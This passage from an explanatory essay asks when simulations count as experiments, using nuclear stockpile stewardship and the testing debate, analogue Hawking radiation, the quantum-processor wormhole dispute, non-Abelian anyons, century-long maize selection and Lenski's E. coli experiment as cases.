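These are real experiments, and the material is dense regardless of how anyone interprets the instrument readings. They test part of what happens in a weapon, but they cannot show what follows once the factor passes 1, just as a model in water at Mach 0.18 cannot show a shock wave. Engineers also test many other parts of a weapon. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, told senators in May 2026 that it runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* by the Russian state news agency TASS.

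In laser fusion, scientists fire powerful lasers to heat and compress a tiny capsule of fuel until some of its atoms fuse. Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* explains that the aim is to study how fusion fuel burns and how matter behaves when a lot of energy is packed into a small space. The fusion is real, so this is a test of the physics, but under conditions very different from those in a weapon. In December 2022, a shot at the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to release more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. It released about 3 megajoules, roughly as much as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. An underground test at 150 kilotons, the limit set by a 1974 treaty, would release about 200 million times as much. Scientists need theory to apply the results of laser shots to weapons, just as the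 engineer who tested a model car in water needed it, and much of that theory is in the codes.

A real explosion can also be a simulation. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, and called this an experiment. An NNSA official later said that the blast had simulated a secret nuclear test, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Workers had prepared a large cavity about 300 metres down, because a cavity weakens the seismic waves that would reveal a test. Both "experiment" and "simulation" seem right, because the researchers produced and measured real seismic waves but used a chemical explosion to stand for a nuclear one. They could learn from it how to detect a nuclear test, but not whether an American bomb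 would work.

### Verification and validation

None of the smaller experiments is a complete nuclear explosion, so the laboratories have to decide how far to trust the codes. Engineers split this into *verification*, which is checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which is checking that the equations match the world well enough for the purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides verification into two parts. Programmers check that the code carries out the method they intended, and that the method gives results close to the true solution of the equations. For the second check, they can use problems with known exact solutions. This is of limited help, because people often run simulations precisely when they have no exact solution for the cases that interest them.

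A programmer can do all of this without new observations, but she can't validate a model that way. Researchers validate a model mainly by comparing the code's output with data from the target system. Where such data are scarce, they can compare parts of the code with experiments on the corresponding parts of the system. For example, they can use subcritical experiments to check how a code treats compressed material, and laser shots to check how it treats fusion. To check whether the parts of the code work together in a full nuclear explosion, the laboratories have only the records of old tests, the last of which took place in 1992.

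Old test results are also a weaker check on a code than new ones. The scientists behind Bravo had to give their forecast before the explosion, so they could not adjust it afterwards. A programmer who already knows the results of every test can adjust her code until it matches them, perhaps without noticing how much she has relied on them. She can reduce the problem by setting some results aside and testing whether the code predicts them, but only if nobody used them to build the code.

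Winsberg argues that verification and validation can't be cleanly separated. The equations in a simulation are usually a compromise between what describes the system best and what a computer can handle, so researchers have rarely validated the equations in isolation. Programmers sometimes choose equations whose faults will cancel the errors made in solving them. They get good results by adjusting the model and the method of calculation together, much as someone calibrates a new instrument, which makes it hard to say what checking each separately would mean.

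The heated rod shows how errors can cancel. With one long time step, the program calculated that the hot spot cooled to 50 degrees, whereas an accurate solution of the same equations gives 60.7. Suppose that a real rod also loses heat to the air, which the equations ignore, and that a thermometer on it reads 50. The crude program matches the thermometer, and a more accurate calculation would match it less well. But if the rod were wrapped in insulation, it would be at 60.7 degrees and the crude program would still give 50.

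A code could fit the old nuclear tests for the same kind of reason and then go wrong for a weapon that has aged or has a new design. The two checks are still useful, since the programmer with the rod would notice something odd if she shortened the time step and the match got worse. But this possibility counts against the 2009 argument by the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss that trust in a simulation divides into a familiar question about the model and a purely mathematical one about the solution. Winsberg replies that whether a solution is close enough is a practical question that depends on how the researchers want to use it. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994 to the word "validation" itself, saying that only logical arguments are valid and that calling a model valid could make people trust it too much.

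### The order to resume testing

On 29 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis", citing other countries' testing programmes. He did not specify explosions, and officials interpreted the post differently, as Losey reported in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called testing a responsible way to make sure the weapons work. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said on 2 November that the tests under discussion were "system tests" of a weapon's other parts, with no nuclear explosion.

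Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to command US nuclear forces, also said that the order did not necessarily mean a detonation, since neither Russia nor China had recently carried out an explosive nuclear test. He was "absolutely confident" in the arsenal's reliability, according to Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe, reliable* (2025). Other officials have since accused both countries of secret underground explosions, which both governments deny. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said that testing on an "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge atmospheric explosions, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026).

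The government has not argued that the codes have failed. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the laboratories completed their yearly certification on 22 September 2025, a few weeks before the president's post. Wright told senators in May 2026 that the laboratory directors and the commander of nuclear forces had again certified the weapons on the basis of non-explosive tests. He added that the president might want an explosion for other reasons. One such reason could be to impress other countries, and a computer run could not replace an explosion for that purpose. But Williams told the same hearing that America's adversaries had no doubts about how well its weapons work.

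Supporters of testing argue that the warheads are aging and that new ones are needed. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China. The argument about new designs seems the stronger criticism of the codes, because the more a design differs from those in the old records, the less those records can validate a prediction about it. Some analysts expect the NNSA's work on new warheads to lead to demands for explosive tests.

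A few explosions would not establish how reliable the existing weapons are, though. Even if half the weapons of one type were duds, a single test would succeed half the time. To be 95 per cent confident from test results alone that fewer than one in twenty would fail, testers would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. With fewer tests, they would also have to rely on theory or on evidence that the weapons are all alike. The government's plan for a test within 36 months of an order assumes an existing weapon and "limited diagnostics". Such a test might reveal an unexpected yield, as Bravo did, but the limited data might not explain it.

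On 18 November 2026, Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, gave a different reason to resume testing, according to Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again* (2026). He was more concerned about what the bombs do to electronics than about whether they work. He said the models of these effects were made for transistors thousands of times larger than those in a modern phone, so nobody knows what would keep working after an attack.

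If he is right about the models, validation has failed, because the target has changed since anyone collected the data. It is less clear that a nuclear test is the remedy. Laboratory machines can expose chips to bursts of radiation and strong electric fields, which would test part of the problem. An underground explosion could add to that, but it would not reproduce the electromagnetic pulse from a bomb high above the Earth, and a treaty has barred the United States from testing in the atmosphere or in space since 1963.

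Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, accepts that explosive tests would teach scientists something, but he told The New York Times, in *Trump's Talk of Nuclear Tests Recalls Fears of the Cold War*, that the United States has "much more to lose" than to gain. It has carried out far more tests than Russia or China and has much better computational tools, and he argues that a new round of testing would let both countries catch up. New tests are probably most useful to countries with the fewest past results to check their codes against.

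In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept: US Still Assessing How to Test Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). By October the government had still not said clearly whether it would conduct any. In November Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to enforce the test ban treaty, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the worldwide moratorium still stood, but warned that if one major nuclear power broke it, others would very probably follow (*Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*).

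## Sonic black holes and quantum processors

In *analogue simulation*, researchers use one physical system to stand for another that obeys equations of the same form. The two systems can be far less alike than a chemical explosion and a nuclear one. Physicists have used sound in a moving fluid to stand for light near a black hole, and a few quantum bits to stand for a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel through space. These experiments involve real physical processes, but physicists and philosophers disagree about whether the results are evidence about black holes or wormholes.

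### Hawking radiation

A black hole's gravity is so strong that nothing, including light, can escape after crossing a boundary called the *horizon*. In 1974 Stephen Hawking applied quantum theory to the space around a black hole and found that the black hole should nevertheless glow faintly, with the same mix of energies as a warm object. In the usual rough picture, pairs of particles appear at the horizon, and one of each pair escapes while the other falls in.

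Nobody has detected this glow. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the microwave radiation that fills space is at 2.7 degrees. *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (Thébault, 2016) compares the search to looking for the heat of an ice cube against an exploding nuclear bomb.

Hawking's calculation also has a weak point, known as the *trans-Planckian problem*. If one traces the escaping particles back in time towards the horizon, their wavelengths shrink below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect current theories to fail. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) therefore raises the possibility that the radiation is only an artefact of applying an approximation outside its valid range.

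### A horizon for sound

The physicist William Unruh found a similar problem that people could study in a laboratory. If a river speeds up towards a waterfall, a fish's screams can travel upstream only where the water moves more slowly than sound. Where the water moves faster, it carries them over the edge. The place where the two speeds match is a horizon for sound, and physicists call such a system a *dumb hole*, meaning a mute one.

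In 1981 Unruh showed that small sound waves in a suitable flow obey an equation of the same form as the one for waves near a black hole. He could therefore repeat Hawking's calculation with sound in place of light. It predicts that phonons, the smallest units of sound, will stream away from the sonic horizon at a temperature of

T = (ħ / 2πk) × d(v − c)/dx

Here v is the speed of the flow, c is the speed of sound, x is distance along the flow, and ħ and k are constants of nature. The last factor is how steeply v − c rises at the horizon, so a more sudden waterfall gives a higher temperature.

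The fluid calculation has the same weak point as Hawking's. If the sound waves are traced back far enough, they become shorter than the gaps between atoms, and at that scale there is no continuous fluid to carry them. But physicists understand atoms well, and they can build the fluid and see whether the radiation appears anyway. In Physics Today's *Experimental black hole evaporation*, Unruh describes dumb holes (sonic black holes) as a possible test of the assumptions in Hawking's calculation.

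### Eight thousand cold atoms

Jeff Steinhauer's group at the Technion in Israel built a dumb hole from a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share one quantum state and flow together. In 2016 Steinhauer reported signs of Hawking radiation in 4,600 runs made over six days. The group then improved the apparatus and measured the radiation's spectrum (Muñoz de Nova, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018, *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature*). They used 8,000 rubidium atoms and repeated the experiment 7,400 times.

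A narrow laser beam held the atoms in a long, thin cloud. A second laser created a sudden drop in energy, which the researchers swept along the cloud so that the atoms flowed over it. Before the drop, the atoms flowed at 0.23 millimetres per second and sound travelled at 0.52, so a sound wave could travel upstream at 0.29. After the drop, the atoms flowed at 0.90 and sound travelled at only 0.31, so a wave heading upstream was carried downstream at 0.59.

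The quantity v − c therefore rose by 0.88 millimetres per second across the horizon. If it had risen evenly over 3 thousandths of a millimetre, Unruh's formula would give about 0.36 billionths of a degree. The researchers predicted 0.35 billionths from the profile they measured. That is more than a hundred times colder than a black hole with the mass of the Sun.

They could detect something so faint because, unlike an astronomer, they could see both sides of the horizon. If phonons form in pairs, a ripple in density outside the horizon should be correlated with a ripple at a matching distance inside. Noise hides this correlation in any one image, but comparing the same two points over thousands of runs reveals it. The researchers worked out the strength of the correlation at each wavelength, and it agreed well with the prediction for a temperature of 0.35 billionths of a degree, which had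 no adjustable numbers. In a follow-up, *Spontaneous Hawking radiation and beyond*, Kolobov, Golubkov and colleagues (2019) found that the radiation built up, held steady for a while, and ended when a second horizon formed inside the first.

According to Physics World's *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole*, some earlier reports of Hawking radiation in laboratory systems turned out to be wrong and others remain in dispute. Many of the experiments show only *stimulated* radiation, in which researchers send waves at a horizon and observe how it converts them. A real black hole's radiation would be spontaneous, as the radiation in Steinhauer's experiment seems to be.

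More recently, physicists made a horizon with a pulse of light and saw the pulse recoil as it produced stimulated radiation. Live Science's *Physicists made a black hole out of light* reports that a small fraction of the pulse's own light shifted in colour. A similar recoil would make a real black hole lose mass and eventually evaporate. But Unruh's analogy covers only how waves move against a fixed background. How the background responds depends on optics in the laboratory and on gravity in space, and the analogy does not imply that these responses are alike.

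### The argument that the atoms tell us about black holes

Steinhauer thought his result was relevant to real black holes. The spectrum he measured had no features that could carry information, and he took this as a hint about what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Quanta Magazine reported in 2019 that most researchers in quantum gravity disagreed, although some philosophers took his side. The physicist Daniel Harlow had earlier called such experiments amusing engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes".

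Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg give the main argument on Steinhauer's side in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017). They start with two systems, each with a model that describes it well enough under certain conditions. The two models have the same mathematical form. Researchers want to know whether something happens in one system but can't observe it there, so they look for its counterpart in the other.

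The shared form is not enough by itself, as they admit. Their example is the force between two masses and the force between two electric charges:

F = G m₁m₂/r² and F = K q₁q₂/r²

The electric force between two charges and the gravitational force between two masses both fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. But two positive charges repel each other and two masses never do, so someone who had studied only charges could easily expect masses to repel too. Applying results from one system to another therefore requires both a shared mathematical form and a reason to think that the differences between the systems don't matter to the effect being studied.

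For Hawking radiation, Dardashti and colleagues find this reason in *universality*. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold showed in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the radiation hardly depends on what the medium is like at the smallest scales. If that is right, it shouldn't matter much whether the medium is made of atoms or is space itself. Experiments can support the idea by finding the radiation in several very different media, such as cold atoms, water and light. Dardashti and colleagues claimed only that Hawking's prediction could be confirmed in this way, not that anyone had yet done so.

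With Stephan Hartmann, they later put the argument in terms of probability in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016). Suppose a physicist thinks it 50 per cent likely that universality holds. She gives Hawking's model of black holes an 80 per cent chance of being right if universality holds and 40 per cent if it doesn't, or 60 per cent overall. She gives a sonic experiment a 90 per cent chance of finding radiation if universality holds and 30 per cent if it doesn't. If the experiment finds radiation, her confidence in universality should rise to 75 per cent, and her confidence in Hawking's model should rise to 70 per cent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40). More successes in other media could raise her confidence in the model further, but never above 80 per cent.

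### The objection that this assumes the answer

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. It presupposes that Hawking's model describes real black holes, which would mean that they radiate. Experiments with cold atoms can show that anything the model describes will radiate, but not that the model describes black holes, because nobody has been able to check that.

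In the example, the physicist's confidence rose only because she had already decided that universality was relevant to black holes. If she had given Hawking's model a 60 per cent chance whether or not universality held, her confidence would have stayed at 60 per cent after any number of experiments. Crowther and colleagues find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us more and more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They also point out that Unruh and Schützhold's conditions break a symmetry of relativity at very small scales, and that other experiments make such a violation unlikely.

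They compare this to a dispute about minds. A functionalist thinks anything with the right organisation is conscious, so each conscious human she meets might make her slightly more confident that a country with that organisation would be conscious too. A dualist, who thinks consciousness takes more than organisation, would say that meeting more humans gives us no evidence about the country.

Crowther and colleagues would nonetheless call Steinhauer's work an experiment, and they prefer "analogue experiment" to "analogue simulation". As far as physicists know, a dumb hole and a black hole may be the same kind of system for this purpose, much as a pendulum and an electrical circuit are both oscillators. But physicists can check that a pendulum behaves as an oscillator, whereas they have not yet detected Hawking radiation from a black hole. If they did, dumb holes could become ordinary test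 systems for black holes. Until then, such experiments can show that the effect is possible in some medium and how well it persists when that medium changes.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think that both sides go too far. They agree that finding the radiation in many media adds little by itself, but they argue that the objection is too strong, because it would also have ruled out Galileo's case for mountains on the Moon. He saw dark patches that looked like the shadows mountains cast on Earth, and he had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the Moon too, which nobody had confirmed. The comparison is fair, except that Galileo could watch the patches change as the Sun's angle changed, and nobody can yet make a similar check on a black hole's radiation.

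Their own claim is more modest. Physicists know that the fluid equations fail at the scale of atoms, so if the radiation appears anyway, that failure did not prevent it. Black holes and dumb holes also share features that one can recognise without trusting Hawking's model, such as a stable horizon and a top speed for the waves. The result therefore gives some reason to worry less about the trans-Planckian problem, although Nappo and Cangiotti think that only something like direct observation could provide strong confirmation.

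This seems the most reasonable position, because Roush's argument for experiments applies only when the object studied shares the relevant unknown feature with the target. For Hawking radiation, that feature is how space behaves at the smallest scales near a horizon. A cloud of rubidium can't be used to test this, because its behaviour at small scales is that of atoms. It can show that the radiation survives when the cloud stops behaving like a smooth fluid, which makes it more plausible that the radiation would also survive if space stopped being smooth.

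The objection is weaker where physicists can test the theory of the target in other ways. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that this is true of laboratory models of the expanding universe. Physicists can study the universe as a whole, though certain situations in its history may be inaccessible.

### A wormhole in nine qubits

A quantum processor can also represent something that nobody has observed. Its basic units, called qubits, can be in a blend of 0 and 1, and several can be *entangled*, meaning they share a state that one can't describe qubit by qubit. In 2022 Daniel Jafferis, Maria Spiropulu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had observed "traversable wormhole dynamics" using nine qubits on Google's Sycamore processor.

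The connection with wormholes comes from *holographic duality*, the idea that some quantum systems without gravity are mathematically equivalent to other systems with gravity. One such system without gravity is the Sachdev–Ye–Kitaev (SYK) model, in which many particles interact in groups of four with random strengths. When the number of particles is very large, the model behaves like a simple kind of black hole. Two entangled copies correspond to two black holes connected by a wormhole.

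The team put a qubit's state into the left-hand copy and let it spread until no small part of the copy held it. They then briefly linked the two copies, and the state re-formed in the right-hand copy. This is a form of quantum teleportation. In the gravitational description, the link sends negative energy into the wormhole, which holds it open long enough for a particle to pass through. A link of the opposite sign should work less well, and the team observed this difference.

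Even a small version of the SYK model was too complicated for the processor. With ten particles in each copy, it has 210 interaction terms. Weinstein (2023) explains in *The Neverending Story of the Eternal Wormhole and the Noisy Sycamore* that the team used machine learning to find a substitute with seven particles and only five terms.

Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023), in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, argue that the substitute lost the features that mattered. Its five terms all *commute*, meaning that applying them in a different order gives the same result. Such a system tends to return to earlier states, whereas a disturbance that falls into a black hole should fade for good. The original paper averaged over all the particles and found that disturbances faded. Kobrin and colleagues looked at the particles one by one and found large, repeated revivals.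 An average can hide these revivals, just as the average position of many pendulums swinging out of step can look settled while every pendulum is still moving.

Kobrin and colleagues also found that the substitute resembled the SYK model only for the two particles the team had used to train it. The team had cited size winding, a regular pattern in how information spreads, as a sign of gravity. But Kobrin and colleagues found that small commuting systems often show this pattern, even when random numbers replace the trained ones.

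The wormhole team, Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2023), replied within weeks in *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"*. They say the important behaviour is the system's behaviour at the moment of teleportation, about 2.8 in the model's units of time. They accept that revivals occur by about time 10. When they added a sixth term that doesn't commute with the others, the revivals shrank but the teleportation hardly changed. They found that the untrained particles also show the pattern, but later, as lighter particles would if they took longer to cross a wormhole. Of 1,000 random models, only 3 per cent matched theirs for all the particles, though 29 per cent did for the best two.

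The reply answers some of the technical criticism, but it also makes the original claim seem more modest. If the model resembles gravity only for a short time, and the team chose it because it gave the right signal at that time, the signal is weak evidence that the model has anything to do with gravity. Jafferis and colleagues accept that its behaviour can always be explained without mentioning gravity.

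Physicists could not have learned much about wormholes from the run on Sycamore. Nine qubits have 512 basic states, so an ordinary laptop can calculate their behavior, and the team needed such calculations to train the model. If Sycamore's output had differed from the calculations, the team would have suspected the processor. Beisbart's over-control argument about computer programs applies here too, because quantum theory and the team's choice of model already implied the result.

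*The Synge G-Method* (2023) says that the team simulated a system that might correspond to a wormhole, and that a quantum computer's own gravity is far too weak to make one. A defender could answer that nobody meant a tunnel through the laboratory, and that if the two descriptions are equivalent, neither is more real than the other. But that answer works only if the duality holds for this particular system. Physicists have good evidence for the duality in the large SYK model, and a system of seven particles with five commuting terms is very different from that model.

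### Particles that remember the order of events

In 2023 physicists from the company Quantinuum, Harvard and Caltech reported that they had created *non-Abelian anyons* on a quantum processor. They described this as realising a state of matter, a claim much easier to defend than the one about the wormhole.

Anyons are particle-like disturbances that can exist in certain two-dimensional quantum systems. When two of them trade places, the state of the whole system can change in ways it never would with ordinary particles. Operations are called "non-Abelian" if their order matters. For example, giving a square a quarter turn and then flipping it over produces a different result from flipping it first. With non-Abelian anyons, the final state depends on the order in which they moved around each other, so the state contains a kind of record of their paths. Some physicists hope to use this to protect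 quantum computers from errors.

The processor used trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in place while lasers change their states. The researchers entangled 27 ions in a pattern called D₄ topological order, named after the symmetries of a square. They then created anyons and moved them along paths that trace out Borromean rings in space and time, which are three loops that hold together even though no two are linked. The researchers measured an effect from these paths that Abelian anyons would not have shown.

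A laptop can also simulate this by storing about 134 million numbers that describe the state of 27 qubits. But the ions are entangled in the D₄ pattern, and nothing in the laptop is. Topological order is the right pattern of entanglement in any material, just as a knot can be tied in string or wire, so the ions have it.

Anyone who thinks a phase of matter needs internal forces that help keep it stable can still reasonably object that the researchers made only part of one. In a solid with this kind of order, the forces between its parts would mean that creating anyons takes energy, and this would help keep the state stable. In the processor, lasers assemble the state step by step, and no such forces hold it there. The researchers made the state and its anyons, but not a material that would settle into that state by itself.

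### Changing the labels

Sound moves through cold atoms in a sonic black hole, and qubits or ions become entangled in a quantum processor. These are physical processes, not just stored descriptions. To see what else is really there, one can change the labels without changing the physics.

Steinhauer's work is an experiment on sound in a condensate, because his atoms would have flowed faster than sound past a certain point, with matching ripples on either side, even if nobody had ever thought of black holes. His conclusions about black holes concern a different system, and real phonons don't support them without an argument that the two systems are alike in the relevant way.

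The Sycamore run was a real case of teleportation whether or not it is called a wormhole, because the label does not change the measurements. Unless the duality holds for that model, the run was at most a simulation of a wormhole. Because the team had built the model to give the expected signal, the run did not test whether wormholes behave that way.

Calling the anyons something else wouldn't change the outcome, which depends on how the researchers moved them. The claim here is about the ions themselves, so the run was an experiment on the state it produced. If a physicist used the same 27 ions to predict how anyons behave in a solid, however, the solid would be her target, and she would need a reason to think it behaves like the ions.

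## Breeding programmes and bacteria evolving in flasks

A cattle breeder who wants more milk breeds from the cows that give the most and from bulls whose female relatives give the most. After several generations, the herd gives more milk. This is evolution rather than a simulation of it, because the animals really do vary, reproduce and pass on their genes. The herd's milk yield rises whether or not anyone takes the cows to represent something else.

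A breeder's claims usually concern her own herd, so she doesn't need to argue that one system behaves like another, as a physicist must when using 27 ions to learn about a solid. She may not even be experimenting. If she watches her animals only to decide which to keep, she is like a potter who watches clay only to shape it. Charles Darwin, however, used breeding as evidence about something else. He argued that if pigeon fanciers could change a breed by choosing the parents, wild species could also change when some individuals left more offspring than others. The pigeons were the object he studied, and wild species were the target.

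### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the progress from one generation to the next with a short formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the average of the chosen parents lies above the average of the whole population. The response is how far the average of their offspring lies above that same population average. Heritability, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring. If the parents average 10 units above the population average and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring should average 3 units above it. The other 7 units came from things the parents could not pass on, such as better feed, luck on the day of measurement, or combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up.

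Someone who simulates a breeding programme has to supply the heritability, either directly as a number such as 0.3 or indirectly through the effects of many genes and the amount of random non-genetic variation. In a real programme, the breeder calculates it from measurements of the parents and offspring. She divides the response (how far the offspring's average is above the original population's) by the selection differential (how far the selected parents' average was above it), which gives the *realised heritability*. If the parents were 10 units above the population mean and their offspring are only 1 unit above it, the realised heritability is 0.1, even if she was sure that it was 0.3.

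### Trying out a scheme on a computer

Breeding a generation of cattle takes years and a lot of money, so breeders often simulate several schemes before paying for one. Programs such as AlphaSimR create founders with simulated genomes and assign effects to some of the genes. They then simulate mating, the shuffling of genes and imperfect measurement, and apply the breeder's rule for choosing parents. Breeders can simulate twenty years of two schemes hundreds of times and compare each scheme's genetic gain and how quickly inbreeding reduces genetic variation.

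Suppose a breeder can either select young animals on one measurement each or wait twice as long and select on the average of ten. She keeps the same share of animals either way, and repeated measurements of an animal differ only by chance. If the selection differential on a single measurement is 10 units and heritability is 0.3, two generations of the quick scheme gain 6 units, while one generation of the slow scheme gains about 4.9. If heritability is 0.1, the gains are 2 and about 2.3. Averaging helps more when heritability is low because chance then accounts for more of the variation between single measurements.

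Which scheme is better therefore depends on a number that the calculation cannot provide. The breeder has to estimate it from records of real animals, and if her estimate is wrong, the program may recommend the wrong scheme even if its calculations are correct.

### A century of maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reviews more than a hundred generations of this selection. Hopkins started with one variety, Burr's White, and bred four strains from it, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. In each generation, the breeders analysed individual ears and planted seed from about one in five.

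*Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) reports that the original variety contained 4.70 per cent oil and 10.92 per cent protein. Ten generations of selection raised oil to 7.37 per cent in the high-oil strain and protein to 14.26 per cent in the high-protein strain. After about a hundred generations, these levels had reached about 22 per cent and about 27 per cent, and both were still rising. The low strains had stopped responding to selection by generation 76.

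The realised heritability of oil content was 0.50 over the first nine generations but only 0.08 between generations 59 and 88. Yet the high-oil strain still gained 0.16 percentage points per generation late in the experiment, compared with 0.22 at the start. The breeder's equation implies that the chosen ears were about 0.4 points above their strain's average at first and about 2 points above it later. This fits an earlier finding that selection for high oil made the ears in that strain differ more from one another.

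Heritability also depends on growing conditions. After the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the realised heritability of protein in the high-protein strain rose from 0.07 to 0.12. Dudley suggests that the fertiliser let plants with genes for more protein make use of them. A simulation with heritability fixed at 0.07 would have missed this rise, and its programmer could have included it only if she already knew how fertiliser affects heritability.

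Forecasts for the strains were often poor. In *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*, Leng (1961) found that extending past trends gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least 9 of 12 cases over 61 generations. A formula for the response to selection was also generally inaccurate, but an analysis of the parts of the kernel that determine its oil content gave very accurate predictions for the high-oil strain. Dudley concludes that progress over the whole century was "much greater than could have been predicted".

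One likely reason is that many genes affect oil content and the useful versions were rare at the start. Dudley estimated in 1977 that about 54 genetic factors separated the high-oil and low-oil strains, and that the version favouring oil made up a quarter of the copies in Burr's White. A plant has two copies of each factor, or 108 in all, so an average founder would have had 27 favourable copies. If the factors were independent, the standard deviation would have been 4.5, and a plant with 108 favourable copies would have been 18 standard deviations above the mean. No founder came close to that, but selection over many generations could bring the copies together.

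Interactions between genes may also have helped, because a gene with no effect in one genetic background can matter in another. Dudley cites simulations in which such interactions prolonged the response to selection. The simulations showed that this explanation could work, but the evidence that it applied to maize came from crossing real strains. When researchers crossed high-oil with low-oil plants, the offspring had less oil than the average of the two parents, which would not happen if each gene only added its own effect.

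The Illinois programme was both practical breeding and an experiment. Smith wrote that its purpose was to adapt maize to special uses, while later researchers used the strains to find out how genes control oil and protein.

### Twelve flasks

Breeders choose which organisms reproduce, but nobody makes that choice in the best-known experiment on evolving bacteria. The biologist Richard Lenski started the experiment on 24 February 1988 with twelve flasks of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. All twelve populations descend from one ancestor, but six carry a genetic marker that changes the colour of their colonies without affecting their growth.

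Each day, according to Lenski's *Introduction to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE)*, a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, then run out of glucose and stop growing until the next day. That growth amounts to about 6⅔ doublings, or generations, a day. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later thaw and grow alongside bacteria descended from them.

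Researchers can measure how much the bacteria have improved by growing them together with their ancestors. Suppose they mix equal numbers of evolved and ancestral cells, the total population grows hundredfold in a day, and there are then four evolved cells for every ancestral one. The evolved cells have multiplied 160-fold and the ancestral cells 40-fold. The evolved cells' relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates, log 160 ÷ log 40, or about 1.38.

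The researcher who moves the 1 per cent takes a random sample rather than picking the fastest growers. Fast growers are more common in it only because they have already left more descendants. If she measured colonies and kept the largest, she would be breeding bacteria. Lenski chose the temperature and the food, which influenced which traits would help, but he did not have to know what those traits were. The source of variation also differs. The Illinois maize breeders began with a varied population and combined its genes through sexual reproduction, whereas these bacteria are strictly asexual and, as Lenski noted in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, all their variation comes from new mutations.

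After 10,000 generations, three of the twelve bacterial populations had mutation rates about a hundred times the original rate. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, explains that this was unexpected because most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a well-adapted population in a constant environment would seem likely to keep its rate steady or lower it. But a mutation can damage the machinery that corrects copying errors, and that cell's descendants then mutate more often. Occasionally one of them gets a helpful mutation, and because the bacteria don't exchange genes, the damaged repair gene spreads along with it.

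In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate. The liquid had always contained citrate, which helps the cells take up iron, but *E. coli* normally can't eat it. Mauger (2025) reports in *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* that the flask became visibly cloudier because it held more cells. The researchers had expected a single winning strain in each flask, but in one of them two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

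The experiment moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022 and returned with him to Michigan State University three years later. Barrick (2025) says in *Return of the coli* that his team restarted it on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace, without interruptions, it would have reached about 85,000 generations by December 2026. When the experiment passed 80,000 generations in 2024, Barrick noted that the other eleven populations still could not feed on citrate.

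### Simulating the flasks

Lenski's group has also written a program that simulates populations like these. Izutsu, Lake and colleagues used it in *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (2024) to study how much of a population to discard each day for it to adapt as fast as possible. Keeping more cells saves more of the helpful mutations, but with fewer cells the survivors go through more generations before the glucose runs out, so a helpful mutation spreads further each day.

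The user must give the program the rate of helpful mutations, their average benefit, and how quickly that benefit shrinks as the bacteria improve. When Izutsu and colleagues made helpful mutations extremely rare, fitness rose most with an eightfold daily dilution. When they used the much higher rate estimated from Lenski's flasks, a hundredfold dilution was best over 150 days. Running the program could not show which rate was right.

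The researchers grew 48 real populations of bacteria for 150 days, using four different dilutions. The bacteria improved more with hundredfold and thousandfold dilutions than with eightfold, as the simulation with common mutations had predicted. But the simulation's prediction for the twofold dilution was wrong. Each population had started as an equal mix of two marked strains, and a shift in the mix showed that a helpful mutation was spreading in one of them. The ratio never shifted by a factor of two within 150 days in 100 simulated populations, but it did in nine of the ten real populations the researchers analysed.

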